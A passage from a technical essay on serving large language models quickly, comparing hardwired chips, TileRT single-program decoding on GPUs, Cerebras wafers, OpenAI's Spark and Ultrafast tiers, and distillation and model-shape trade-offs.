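If it does, one suitable job for them would be drafting tokens for speculative decoding. In the earlier example, with five drafted tokens per round, each finished token took 9 milliseconds. A drafting model as fast as the HC1 would reduce that to about 6, if the transfer between chips took no time. Quantisation errors in the drafting model would slow generation somewhat but would not reduce the quality of the output. Even if the share of accepted tokens fell from 80% to 70%, each finished token would take only about 7.3 milliseconds.

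### A model that nobody can recall

*AI baked into silicon* compares hardwired chips with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In both cases, the developer can't see how people use the model and can't take it back. If a dangerous flaw turns up after a million devices have been sold, the manufacturer can't replace the parameters. The essay concludes that developers need to test a model thoroughly before putting it into silicon, and that current testing methods are far from comprehensive.

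Chips are harder to spread than files, because each copy has to come from a factory. They are also harder to alter, though an attacker who gained access to the adapter memory might be able to remove a model's safeguards. A manufacturer could use the same memory to correct some kinds of bad behaviour, as long as the device can receive updates. According to the essay, the cheapest chips are too weak to help much with something like a biological weapon, and the greater concern is that someone could use thousands of them to produce disinformation.

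For now these risks are mostly hypothetical. The HC1 is a 200-watt card for servers, and Taalas offered it as an online service that it could switch off. Its model was already free to download, so the chip gave nobody access to anything new. That would change if a company sold devices containing a model it had kept secret, since every buyer would own a copy of the parameters. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates that extracting them from a hardwired chip would cost an attacker 25 times as much as copying them from ordinary storage.

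Owners may also benefit because nobody can withdraw the model. A hospital could run the model on its own chips without sending patients' data to another company, and a government could run public services on chips that no foreign supplier can switch off.

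## Can ordinary GPUs catch up through software?

A company that wants faster answers may be able to speed up the GPUs it already owns instead of buying new chips. With conventional software, eight B200 GPUs ran GLM-5 at less than a tenth of the speed their memory bandwidth would allow. Much of the lost time goes to pauses between kernels. TileRT, a program from the open-source group behind the programming language TileLang, removes most of these pauses.

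### One program for the whole of decode

*ForgeMegakernel* (2026) reports 280 to 448 kernel launches per token on an H100. Engineers can record the whole sequence and replay it with one command, but the kernels remain separate, so the GPU still loses the data in its fastest memory each time a kernel ends.

TileRT compiles the whole decode phase into a single program before any request arrives. The host computer starts the program once, and the program then stays on the GPU. According to Shan and colleagues, the compiler cuts the matrices into small blocks, called tiles, and gives different jobs to different groups of GPU threads. While one group multiplies the current tile, another fetches the next one from HBM and a third exchanges results with other GPUs. Intermediate results pass to the next operation through on-chip memory, so the GPU doesn't have to write them to HBM and read them back.

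Software can also assign different tasks to whole GPUs. To save work, GLM-5.1 uses a small component called an indexer to select the most relevant earlier tokens, and compares each new token only with those. In a server with eight GPUs, TileRT runs the indexer on one GPU and the rest of the attention calculation on the other seven.

Many of these ideas come from dataflow chips, such as those made by Groq and Cerebras, in which data moves through a planned sequence of processing units.

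| | Dataflow chips | TileRT on GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead | Groq's compiler assigns every operation to a clock cycle | The compiler plans the work, but the GPU still decides some of the timing |
| Division of labour | Each strip of a Groq chip has one job | Groups of threads, and sometimes whole GPUs, have one job |
| Intermediate results | Pass directly to the next unit | Pass through the GPU's on-chip memory |
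| Parameters | Stay in SRAM | Come from HBM on every run |

TileRT handles only decode and relies on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, for prefill. In a post for vLLM (2026), the TileRT team explains that vLLM processes the prompt and generates the first token. It then sends the KV cache directly to the memory of the GPUs that run TileRT, while the prefill server works on other prompts. A router marks the requests that need high speed, so the same prefill servers can supply both TileRT and conventional decode servers.

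### The August 2026 tests

SemiAnalysis tested TileRT with GLM-5.1 on a server with eight B200 GPUs. The table compares TileRT's speed per user with the best results from conventional software, which used speculative decoding.

| Tokens per second per user | Prompt of 8,000 tokens | Prompt of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TileRT, 8-bit parameters | 340 | 494 |
| Best conventional result, 4-bit | 181 | 256 |
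| Best conventional result, 8-bit | 114 | 136 |

TileRT was almost twice as fast as the best conventional setup, even though its 8-bit parameters take twice as long to read as 4-bit ones. With the long prompt, the best conventional result came from a rack of GB300 GPUs, which are newer and have faster links. Removing kernel launches probably explains only part of the gain. According to *ForgeMegakernel*, separate launches make a decode step on an H100 take 1.06 to 1.45 times as long. The rest may come from calculating while the GPUs exchange data.

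To reach this speed, each TileRT server handles only one request at a time. Its total throughput with the long prompt was 160 tokens per second per GPU, including input tokens. A GB300 rack serving 12 requests delivered about 240 per GPU, and each user received 154 tokens per second.

The gap is much larger for slow, cheap service. In SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200*, conventional software with 4-bit parameters generates 2,792 tokens per second per GPU when each user receives 50 tokens per second, at a cost of $0.17 per million tokens. At the same hourly price per GPU, TileRT would be about seven times as fast for each user, but its tokens would cost 17 times as much, about $2.96 per million. Conventional software also becomes expensive at high speeds, however. Shan and colleagues found that TileRT could be up to 1.9 times as fast for the same cost per output token.

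TileRT's throughput figure may somewhat understate what it can achieve. TileRT took about 3 seconds to write each answer, so eight GPUs alone should have achieved more than 300 tokens per second each, unless prefill was very slow. The figure of 160 per GPU makes sense if SemiAnalysis also counted eight GPUs that did only prefill and were idle most of the time. In a larger installation, those eight could supply several decode servers, and throughput per GPU might nearly double.

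Agents will be a harder test for TileRT. In SemiAnalysis's recorded coding sessions, the median input is 140,000 tokens, and a perfect cache could supply about 99% of a typical input. Shan and colleagues say the critical question is whether TileRT can transfer only the new text at each step. If it has to send the whole cache again, the transfers could use up much of the time it saves. They also plan to test TileRT with two, four and eight requests at once.

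### Fast services from Xiaomi and Z.ai

Two Chinese companies already use TileRT to offer faster versions of their models. Z.ai sells selected business customers a version of GLM-5.1 that generates 400 tokens per second, according to Coinlive. In June 2026, Xiaomi launched a faster version of its trillion-parameter model MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens per second on a single server with eight GPUs.

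Xiaomi changed the model as well as the software. It stored the experts at 4 bits per parameter and kept everything else at the original precision, because experts make up most of the model and are least affected by rounding. It also trained the model to compensate for the rounding, and reports that capability stayed essentially the same.

For speculative decoding, Xiaomi uses a small model that drafts eight tokens in one run rather than one at a time. Each run of the large model then yields an average of 6.3 tokens for code, 5.6 for mathematics and 4.3 for agent tasks. If 1,000 tokens per second is the speed for code, the large model runs about 159 times per second, and the same rate would give about 680 tokens per second for agent tasks. Vercel's *MiMo V2.5 Pro UltraSpeed* lists a range of 500 to 1,000 tokens per second.

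Even so, Xiaomi's GPUs are about as fast as the Cerebras system that ran Kimi K2.6, another trillion-parameter model, at 981 tokens per second. The comparison is rough because the models differ, and because Xiaomi measured its own speed while Artificial Analysis measured the Cerebras speed.

Xiaomi charges three times its normal price for about ten times the speed, and that price may not cover its costs. Vercel lists it at $2.61 per million output tokens. A server that continuously wrote 1,000 tokens per second, for one user at a time, would earn $9.40 an hour from output, or $1.17 per GPU. That is less than the $2 an hour Erdil assumed for an H100. Charges for input could make up the difference, and Xiaomi's own version may serve more than one user at a time.

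Xiaomi calls this a promotional price, and customers have to apply for access. It planned to end the trial after two weeks but later extended it, and the new end date depends on available resources. The trial therefore shows that GPUs can reach this speed, but not that Xiaomi could offer it to everyone at three times the normal price.

### One fleet for fast and cheap service

Shan and colleagues think TileRT's greatest advantage over specialised chips may be flexibility. Xiaomi and Z.ai used some of the GPUs they already had for the fast service, without having to buy a new kind of chip, and they can return those GPUs to ordinary work if demand falls.

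A company that buys specialised chips for its fast service has to decide in advance how many it needs. Suppose it buys enough for 1,000 simultaneous users. If only 500 want the service, half the chips are idle, and if 2,000 want it, the company has to turn half of them away. Moving equipment between data centres can take months. With GPUs, the company could use software to shift chips between its fast service and its other services, even from hour to hour.

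This flexibility is most valuable when demand is hard to predict, and demand for fast tokens is new and uncertain. A company with large, steady demand gains less from it and may prefer chips that deliver fast tokens at a lower cost.

Switching also takes more than changing a setting, because TileRT needs recent drivers and its own copy of the model in a special format. *Running GLM-5.2 5× faster than vLLM* (abhishek.it, 2026) describes renting a B200 server and having to upgrade its drivers before TileRT would start. A large operator can prepare its servers in advance, but it still has to load hundreds of gigabytes of parameters each time it switches a server from another model to TileRT's copy.

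Some specialised chips are flexible too, including Jalapeño, which OpenAI can use for both fast service and cheap service. The argument is strongest against systems such as Groq's and Cerebras's, whose small memories make them an expensive way to serve many users slowly.

### The limit set by HBM

General Compute, a company with a commercial interest in specialised chips, calls TileRT a workaround for hardware that was not designed for dataflow. Shan and colleagues partly agree, writing that software can approach the limit set by HBM but "cannot raise it".

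The limit matters most for dense models. At 16 bits per parameter, eight B200s can run a 70-billion-parameter model at most 457 times per second, however good the software is. For four Cerebras wafers, the estimate in the on-chip memory section was about 5,000 times per second. Speculative decoding yields more tokens per run, but it can do so on either system.

For large mixture-of-experts models, TileRT seems to be well below the limit. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5 needs about 42 gigabytes per token, so the same server could run it about 1,500 times per second. The TileRT team reports an average of 3.2 tokens per run with speculative decoding. If the same average held in SemiAnalysis's test, generating 494 tokens per second took about 154 runs per second. The true limit is lower than 1,500 because checking several tokens at once involves more experts, but it is probably not ten times lower.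 Better software could therefore make such models faster on the same GPUs.

Conventional software is improving too. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens per second per user for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on 16 GB300 GPUs, and up to 370 with speculative decoding. New GPUs also raise the limit, since a Rubin GPU has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of a B200. In November, vLLM (2026) reported 387 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a rack of Rubin GPUs. At that speed, which is probably close to the GB300's maximum, each Rubin GPU had 58 times the throughput of a GB300.

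### What happens when models change?

TileRT shares a weakness with specialised chips in that its speed depends on detailed knowledge of the model. The compiled program fixes the tile sizes, the thread tasks and each GPU's role. If a developer changes how the model's attention or expert selection works, engineers have to redo much of this plan. In August 2026, the public version of TileRT supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and GLM-5.1 was already a generation old.

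Even a small change to a model can stop TileRT from running it. In GLM-5.1, every layer has its own indexer. In GLM-5.2, only every fourth layer has one, and the next three layers reuse its selection. When the developer at abhishek.it tried to load GLM-5.2, TileRT stopped because of the missing indexers. The developer filled the gaps with copied indexers, and the model ran at about 480 tokens per second, roughly five times as fast as with vLLM.

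But this worked only for texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The indexer selects 2,048 earlier tokens, so in a shorter text it selects everything and the copies make no difference. In longer texts, the copies selected the wrong tokens and the model began to repeat itself. The developer could not correct this because all 78 layers run inside one closed program. By 22 June, Baseten (2026), a company that runs models for others, had adapted its own GPU software to the shared indexers and reached more than 280 tokens per second.

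General-purpose software usually supports new models sooner. vLLM could run Kimi K3 on the day it was released, despite the model's new form of attention, and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day it was released in November. These early versions are often much slower than later ones. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* (2026) reports that, at about 50 tokens per second per user, throughput per GPU rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second between April and June.

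OpenAI got three unplanned models running well on Jalapeño within two months, which suggests AI can shorten the delay for specialised chips. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI had no kernels for DeepSeek's form of attention until it prepared for the benchmark, and that Codex wrote them without help from the company's kernel engineers. Throughput at some speeds then more than doubled in less than two weeks. OpenAI is also developing a single program that stays on the chip, similar to TileRT's.

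Two months is still a long time for a company that serves other developers' models. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared little more than three months after Kimi K3, so a two-month port would have taken more than half of that time. The delay matters less to OpenAI, which knows the design of its own models long before release and can prepare the kernels in advance.

AI may help TileRT and similar programs in the same way. *ForgeMegakernel* generates a complete decode program from a description of the model, a job that can take specialists weeks. *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) lets AI agents propose changes to such a program and rejects unsafe ones before they can freeze the GPU. Shan and colleagues, however, find that agents are good at tuning familiar designs but that new ones still need expert judgement. A single large program is also harder to improve automatically, because ordinary measuring tools show how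 long each kernel takes but not what happens inside it.

An operator that has invested in TileRT can still run a new model with vLLM on the same GPUs while it waits for a faster version. The owner of a specialised chip cannot run the new model until someone writes kernels for it, and if the model needs much more memory than the chip's designers expected, new kernels may not be enough.

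## Why would a laboratory build a smaller model for a fast chip?

A laboratory that trains its own models can adapt them to a particular chip. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Spark ran on Cerebras wafers at more than 1,000 tokens per second, but it was clearly less capable than the full model.

### What OpenAI released

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), Spark was a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers. A few companies could also call it from their own software. The model handled only text, up to 128,000 tokens. It had its own usage limit, and OpenAI warned that users might have to queue at busy times. By default Spark made small edits, and it ran tests only when asked.

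OpenAI published the test results as a chart, and The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* lists the values. Both benchmarks test how well agents do software work.

| | Spark | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks solved | 58.4% | 77.3% | 46.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, time per task | 2–3 minutes | 15–17 minutes | not given |

Spark failed 42% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 23% for the full model. On SWE-Bench Pro its accuracy was close to that of GPT-5.3-Codex, which scores 56.8% according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. OpenAI estimated the times by adding up the time for prefill, writing the output, running tools and the network.

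The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, gives the normal speed of GPT-5.3-Codex as 65 tokens per second. By that figure, Spark wrote about 15 times as fast, but it finished the SWE-Bench tasks only five to eight times as fast. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark Now Running at 1K Tokens Per Second* describes a demonstration in which Spark programmed a simple game in 9 seconds, while the full model took nearly 43.

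If both models wrote the same number of tokens in that demonstration, writing took the full model about 36 seconds and everything else took about 7. Spark cut the writing time to between 2 and 3 seconds, but the other 7 seconds didn't change. InfoQ's *OpenAI Codex-Spark Achieves Ultra-Fast Coding Speeds on Cerebras Hardware* reports that one user, Nicholas Van Landschoot, measured a speedup of only 1.37 times in practical tests. He said the 15-fold figure came from a comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex at the setting where it reasons longest.

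### Cutting the other delays

While training Spark, OpenAI found that it also had to speed up the software around the model. It rewrote parts of its inference software, changed how sessions start, and introduced a WebSocket, which keeps the user's program connected to OpenAI's server between requests. These changes cut the overhead of each round trip between program and server by 80%, the overhead per token by 30%, and the time to first token by half.

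To see why this matters more for a fast model, suppose an agent writes 150 tokens at each step and each round trip adds 0.2 seconds.

| | 65 tokens/s | 1,000 tokens/s | 1,000 tokens/s, with 80% less overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.31 s | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Round trip | 0.20 s | 0.20 s | 0.04 s |
| Total per step | 2.51 s | 0.35 s | 0.19 s |
| Speed relative to the first column | 1 | 7 | 13 |

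Without the new connection, an agent using the fast model would spend more than half of each step waiting for the round trip. With the slow model, the new connection would shorten each step by only 6%. OpenAI planned to make it the default for all its models.

Spark also became faster after its launch. Nine days later, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, said it was running at more than 1,200 tokens per second (quoted in Willison, 2026).

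### Did Spark have to fit on one wafer?

Goedecke first thought that OpenAI had made Spark small enough to fit in the chip's memory. He compared it with the fast mode that Anthropic had just introduced for Claude Opus 4.6, which offered up to 2.5 times the usual speed for six times the price. Anthropic served the full model in this mode, and he guessed that it used smaller batches. OpenAI would not have needed a new model to use smaller batches, so he looked to the chip for the reason. A wafer's 44 gigabytes of memory can hold about 20 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 40 billion at 8 bits, and he concluded that Spark was roughly that size.

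Readers then pointed out that Cerebras already served GLM-4.7, a model with about 355 billion parameters, at 1,000 tokens per second. That model can't fit on one wafer at any usual precision. Goedecke corrected his post and now thinks Spark was larger than he first thought and probably ran on several wafers. He added that a model small enough for a single wafer would have been faster than Spark.

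OpenAI has not published Spark's size. Xie and colleagues write that it has the same architecture as GPT-OSS-120B, which would take up 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and so need at least two wafers. However, *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* notes that Cerebras has reported 3,000 tokens per second for GPT-OSS-120B, and suggests that Spark was larger or more complex. Spark's lower speed isn't conclusive evidence of this, because Cerebras may have served Spark to more users at once or with longer prompts.

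Xie and colleagues also call Spark a perfect example of designing a model and its hardware together. If they are right about its architecture, the example is weaker than they suggest, because OpenAI would have picked an existing design that happened to suit the wafer. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, four months before it signed its agreement with Cerebras.

By August 2026 Cerebras was running the full GPT-5.6 Sol on its wafers at up to 750 tokens per second, according to Er, so OpenAI did not have to use a small model to run on the wafer. It more likely chose Spark's size for reasons of cost, speed and timing.

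### What a smaller model saves

A smaller model needs fewer chips per copy. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts of one Cerebras system, which contains one wafer, cost about $450,000. Parts for the 20 or so wafers that run Kimi K2.6 would cost about $9 million, while those for a model that fits on two wafers would cost about $0.9 million. Cerebras's public service reflected this difference in May 2026, when GPT-OSS-120B was the largest model in regular production and larger ones were available only as previews. Cerebras had also withdrawn Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, which Xie and colleagues suspect were too expensive to serve.

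A smaller model also needs less time per token. By Erdil's square-root rule, a dense model with a quarter of the parameters takes about half as long on GPUs. On Cerebras's hardware, each token crosses fewer wafers and usually passes through fewer layers. Cerebras reported 3,000 tokens per second for GPT-OSS-120B, about three times the speed that Artificial Analysis measured for Kimi K2.6.

Third, a smaller model leaves more memory for users. Suppose an operator has 12 wafers, with 528 gigabytes of SRAM in total, and each user's KV cache takes up 2 gigabytes.

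| | One model with 1 trillion parameters | Six copies of a model with 120 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, at 4 bits each | 500 GB | 360 GB |
| Left for KV caches | 28 GB | 168 GB |
| Users at the same time | 14 | 84 |

The operator could give each user more context instead of serving more users. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because smaller models tend to have smaller caches. Even so, Spark's context was too short for some work. 新智元's *OpenAI关停史上最快模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a developer with several large projects who hardly used Spark because reading the code and logs filled the context window.

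The last reason, a temporary one, was that Cerebras was still expanding its data centres and preparing to serve larger models when OpenAI released Spark. 虎嗅网's *Cerebras的故事* (2026) reports that the contract with OpenAI requires 250 megawatts of new capacity each year from 2026 to 2028, but that the capacity Cerebras itself leases might reach only about 43 megawatts by the end of 2026. At 25 kilowatts per wafer, and ignoring all other equipment, 43 megawatts could power about 1,700 wafers, enough for 86 copies of a model that needs 20 wafers or 860 copies of one that needs two. Cerebras (2026) said at Spark's launch that it expected to bring the same speed to the largest frontier models within the year.

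### Fitting the shape of a model to a chip

Two models with equally many parameters can run at very different speeds on the same chip, so designers can also change a model's shape.

Depth matters especially on a wafer, because only one layer's cores work on a token at a time. If Meta had arranged the parameters of Llama 3 70B in 40 layers instead of 80, each layer would have twice as many parameters but also twice as many cores, so it would take as long as before, and there would be half as many layers. On four wafers, the estimated time per token would fall from 200 to about 110 microseconds, raising the maximum speed from 5,000 to about 9,000 tokens per second. The estimate ignores the time cores spend exchanging data, which has to travel further in a larger layer.

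In *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found that shallow models did best, though on very different hardware. They evaluated 1,942 designs for the Jetson Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and cars, and trained 170 of them on 10 billion tokens each. They used the results to fit a formula that predicts a model's error from its shape, and combined this with a calculation of the model's speed. For a single user, the best designs were wide and generally had fewer than 20 layers.

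To test the method, Sun and colleagues picked a design that ran as fast as Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing small model, and trained both on the same data. The new design had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 50.9, compared with 63.1 for Qwen. Both models were tiny and had little training, so the result may not carry over to models like Spark. Sun and colleagues also say that the best design for one chip is not the best for another.

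All of their best designs were mixture-of-experts models. If speed is the only limit, a designer should add as many experts as possible and use only one per token, because unused experts add capability without adding reading time. When memory is the limit, each extra expert takes up space the designer could use for something else. For a model with 2 billion parameters on a device with 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory, they recommend 16 experts with 2 in use.

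A model with more parameters in total needs more wafers, even if it uses the same number per token. Take two models that both use 10 billion parameters per token, one with 100 billion parameters in total and the other with a trillion. For a single request, a GPU server reads about the same amount of data for both. On Cerebras's hardware, at 4 bits per parameter, the first needs two wafers and the second needs 12. A designer would therefore choose fewer experts for a wafer than for chips with HBM.

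The KV cache also depends on the shape of the model. In *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models and found that wider layers with fewer attention heads shrink the cache and raise throughput. Their design with 3 billion parameters had up to 42% more throughput than Llama 3.2 3B, and slightly higher accuracy for the same training budget. They did not vary the number of layers separately, partly because earlier research had found that cutting layers can make a model generalise worse, which is a risk for shallow designs in general.

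Sun and colleagues found that lowering precision from 16 to 8 bits less than doubled the speed, because some operations stay at the higher precision and converting between the two takes time. A laboratory needs to plan for multi-token prediction before training, because the components that draft extra tokens are normally trained with the rest of the model. A wafer-scale chip has little spare arithmetic capacity even when serving one request, so multi-token prediction probably helps there mainly by spreading fixed delays over several tokens.

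### Refitting a finished model

A laboratory can adapt an existing model instead of building a new one for each chip. In *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA adapted GPT-OSS-120B to servers with eight H100 GPUs.

The researchers first made a set of alternatives for each layer. The original model has 128 experts per layer, and the alternatives kept 96, 64, 32, 16 or 8 of them. In 18 of the model's 36 layers, each new token is compared with the entire text. For these layers, the researchers added a version that compares each new token with only the previous 8,192, so its cache stops growing at that length.

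The researchers then put one alternative at a time into the original model and measured the damage. For the experts, they measured how much the model's internal results changed. That method could miss damage to attention, because most tokens are easy to predict from the text just before them. So they scored the attention alternatives with a test of reasoning over long documents.

Finally, an optimisation program picked one version of each layer to minimise the total damage while meeting two speed targets. Throughput had to rise by a factor of 1.6 with 64,000 tokens each of input and output, and by a factor of 1.2 with 4,000 of each.

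| | Result, compared with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 88 billion |
| Experts | 25% fewer, mostly from later layers |
| Layers that read the entire text | 10 instead of 18 |
| KV cache with long texts | 40% smaller |
| Throughput on eight H100s, long texts | 1.63 times |
| Throughput on eight H100s, short texts | 1.22 times |
| Throughput on one H100, long texts | 2.82 times |

The gain was largest on a single H100 because the original model nearly filled the chip's memory and often left room for only one request. This problem is worse on chips that rely on SRAM, so they might gain even more from this kind of refitting.

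After further training, the smaller model's average score was 100.8% of the original's at the highest reasoning setting and 108.2% at the lowest, but it wrote more tokens per answer. Bercovich and colleagues point out that doubling the throughput doesn't help if the answers become twice as long. When they counted finished requests instead of tokens, they found a gain of at most 1.29 times. The experiment measured throughput, so it doesn't show how much sooner a single user would get an answer.

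### Distillation

Removing parts of a model damages it, and Bercovich and colleagues repaired most of the damage with distillation. They had the original model answer a large collection of prompts and trained the smaller model on 84 billion tokens of the resulting text.

Distillation works well partly because a large model can provide more information than ordinary text does. Suppose a training text contains the words "The tenant must pay". In ordinary training, the model learns only that "pay" came next. A large model might give "pay" a probability of 70%, "not" 20% and "vacate" 10%. In one common form of distillation, the small model learns to match all three. Its error for each token is

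−Σ t(v) · ln s(v)

where t(v) is the large model's probability for a token v, s(v) is the small model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the small model gives the three words 70%, 5% and 25%, ordinary training finds nothing to distinguish it from one that gives 70%, 20% and 10%, because both have the same probability for "pay". In distillation, the first has an error of 0.99 and the second has the lowest possible error, 0.80. A developer that can see only a model's answers, and not its probabilities, can still train on the text.

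OpenAI has said only that Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. Goedecke and 虎嗅网 assume that OpenAI used distillation, which is likely but unconfirmed.

Google uses distillation for its Flash models, the smaller and faster members of its Gemini family. Search Engine Journal reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called delay the critical constraint on using AI in Search. It also reports that each new Flash model roughly matches the previous generation's larger Pro model. In an interview with Latent Space, Dean said that a company needs the biggest model to make the smallest one good. Someone therefore has to pay to train the large model first.

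### Do small models catch up fast enough?

虎嗅网 describes Cerebras's high share price as a bet on distillation. If a model with 120 billion parameters can match today's trillion-parameter models within a year, fast chips with little memory will be enough for most work. If it takes much longer, the lack of memory will limit Cerebras.

The broadest measurement supports the bet. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, an index combining several benchmarks, and a ranking based on users' votes. A Cerebras wafer has more memory than a consumer GPU, so a single wafer could hold such a model. But the data are from 2025, when few benchmarks measured the long agent tasks that Spark's users cared about.

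More recent results for Google's models are mixed. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* compares the May 2026 Flash model with an earlier Pro model and with GPT-5.5, which was then one of the strongest models.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, professional tasks (Elo rating) | 1,656 | 1,314 | 1,769 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 72.1% | 77.1% | 85.0% |
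| AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge | 23 | 33 | not given |

On the usual Elo scale, the difference in the first row means that evaluators would prefer Flash's work to the older Pro model's about 88% of the time. Flash still scored lower on puzzles and factual knowledge. Knowledge may be hardest for a small model, which has fewer parameters in which to store facts. Google doesn't publish the size of its Flash models, and it raised the price of this one, so some of the improvement may have come from making the model larger.

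Small models can also improve quickly without closing the gap with large ones. In July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* presented three small models and mentioned that Google had begun training Gemini 4, in its most ambitious run so far. By early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), the company had released four Flash models but not its next flagship. Small models are cheaper to train, so a company can release them more often. But better data and training methods also improve large models, and developers keep getting more computing power to train them. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips doubles every 10 months.

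A one-year lag therefore matters less when a task needs a fixed level of capability than when a programmer always wants the strongest model. Small models will eventually be capable enough for the task, and a fast chip can then do it, but they will still be a year behind the strongest model.

Spark's users seem to have been mostly of the second kind. OpenAI retired the model in September 2026, after seven months. 新智元 reports that Sottiaux cited falling use and the arrival of clearly better models. Some developers regretted the loss, but mainly because Spark's separate usage limit let them keep working after they had used up their main allowance.

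吕 (2026), in *OpenAI“去英伟达化”首个试验品退役，模型行业进入快速淘汰期*, argues that Spark lost its purpose once the full GPT-5.6 Sol ran on the same hardware. This may explain why OpenAI didn't build a successor, but it probably doesn't explain why use of Spark fell. In August only selected API customers had access to the fast version of Sol. Spark's users were mostly ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who had probably moved to stronger models at ordinary speed. 凤凰网's *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026) reported that by November the fast option in Codex was GPT-6.1 Sol at up to 300 tokens per second, a quarter of the speed Spark had reached.

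Search Engine Journal reports that in December 2025 Google began making Gemini 3 Flash the default in AI Mode, the search feature that answers questions directly instead of listing links. Most searches don't need the strongest model, and people expect the results almost at once.

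## Can the largest models be served this fast, and at what price?

Six months after launching Spark, OpenAI put a full flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same kind of chip. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a speed tier, a service option that delivers tokens faster for a higher price. The tier ran the model on Cerebras wafers at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI says this was up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard of about 54 tokens per second. At first only selected customers could use the tier, and the announcement gave no price.

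### Does a fast chip need a small model?

Cerebras (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol runs on its wafers with the same parameters, context settings and reasoning settings as OpenAI's standard version, and has not been distilled or quantised to a lower precision. The model is too large for one wafer, so each wafer holds some of the layers, as with Kimi K2.6.

Ultrafast shows that Cerebras can serve a flagship model at high speed despite having only 44 gigabytes of memory on each wafer. In June, Huxiu's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026) had argued that this limit would hold Cerebras back permanently unless small models caught up quickly. The limit still matters for cost, because a large model needs many wafers and enough users to keep them in use.

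Neither company has published the model's size, its precision or the number of wafers it runs on. "The same precision" could mean 4 bits per parameter or 16, depending on what OpenAI uses on its standard servers. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters would need at least 23 wafers at 4 bits and 91 at 16 bits.

The cost of each token depends more on how many requests are in progress per wafer than on how many wafers the model needs. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts of a one-wafer system cost $450,000, which is about $13 an hour over four years. Running it at 25 kilowatts adds $2.50 an hour if electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A request at 750 tokens per second produces 2.7 million tokens an hour. If there is always one request in progress per wafer, a million tokens cost about $6, whether the model needs 20 wafers or 100, because a longer pipeline also holds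 more requests. With only one request for every ten wafers, a million tokens cost $57.

OpenAI's real cost must be higher, since these figures leave out Cerebras's profit, the data centre and prefill. They also assume the wafers have room for every user's KV cache. But the figures suggest that the main risk in serving a very large model this way is having too few customers. The parts for 91 wafers would cost about $41 million, and OpenAI would need about 91 simultaneous requests to reach the lower cost per token.

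How much OpenAI pays Cerebras is also unclear. According to Huxiu, OpenAI signed a contract worth more than $10 billion, lent Cerebras $1 billion, and received warrants for about 12% of the company at almost no cost. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so OpenAI could recover part of its spending if Cerebras does well.

### Later models on the tier

OpenAI next added GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, to the Ultrafast tier at the end of September. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that the model runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, rather than Cerebras wafers, at up to 8 times the standard speed. An automatically written news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast服务层级*, gives a maximum of 8 times in Codex, 6 times in the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) and 300 tokens per second.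 These figures are plausible, because 6 times the 54 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra would be 324.

Customers therefore can't tell from the name Ultrafast which kind of chip is running the model. OpenAI has not explained why it chose GPUs for Astra. It may have had too few wafers or needed more time to prepare the new model to run on them. Harris, who works for NVIDIA, stresses that OpenAI can move GPUs between training and inference as demand changes.

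The maximum speed on Cerebras was 2.5 times that on the GPUs. This isn't a fair comparison of the hardware, because Astra is a different model and may be larger. But the GPU result shows that a laboratory can make a flagship model several times faster without buying specialised chips.

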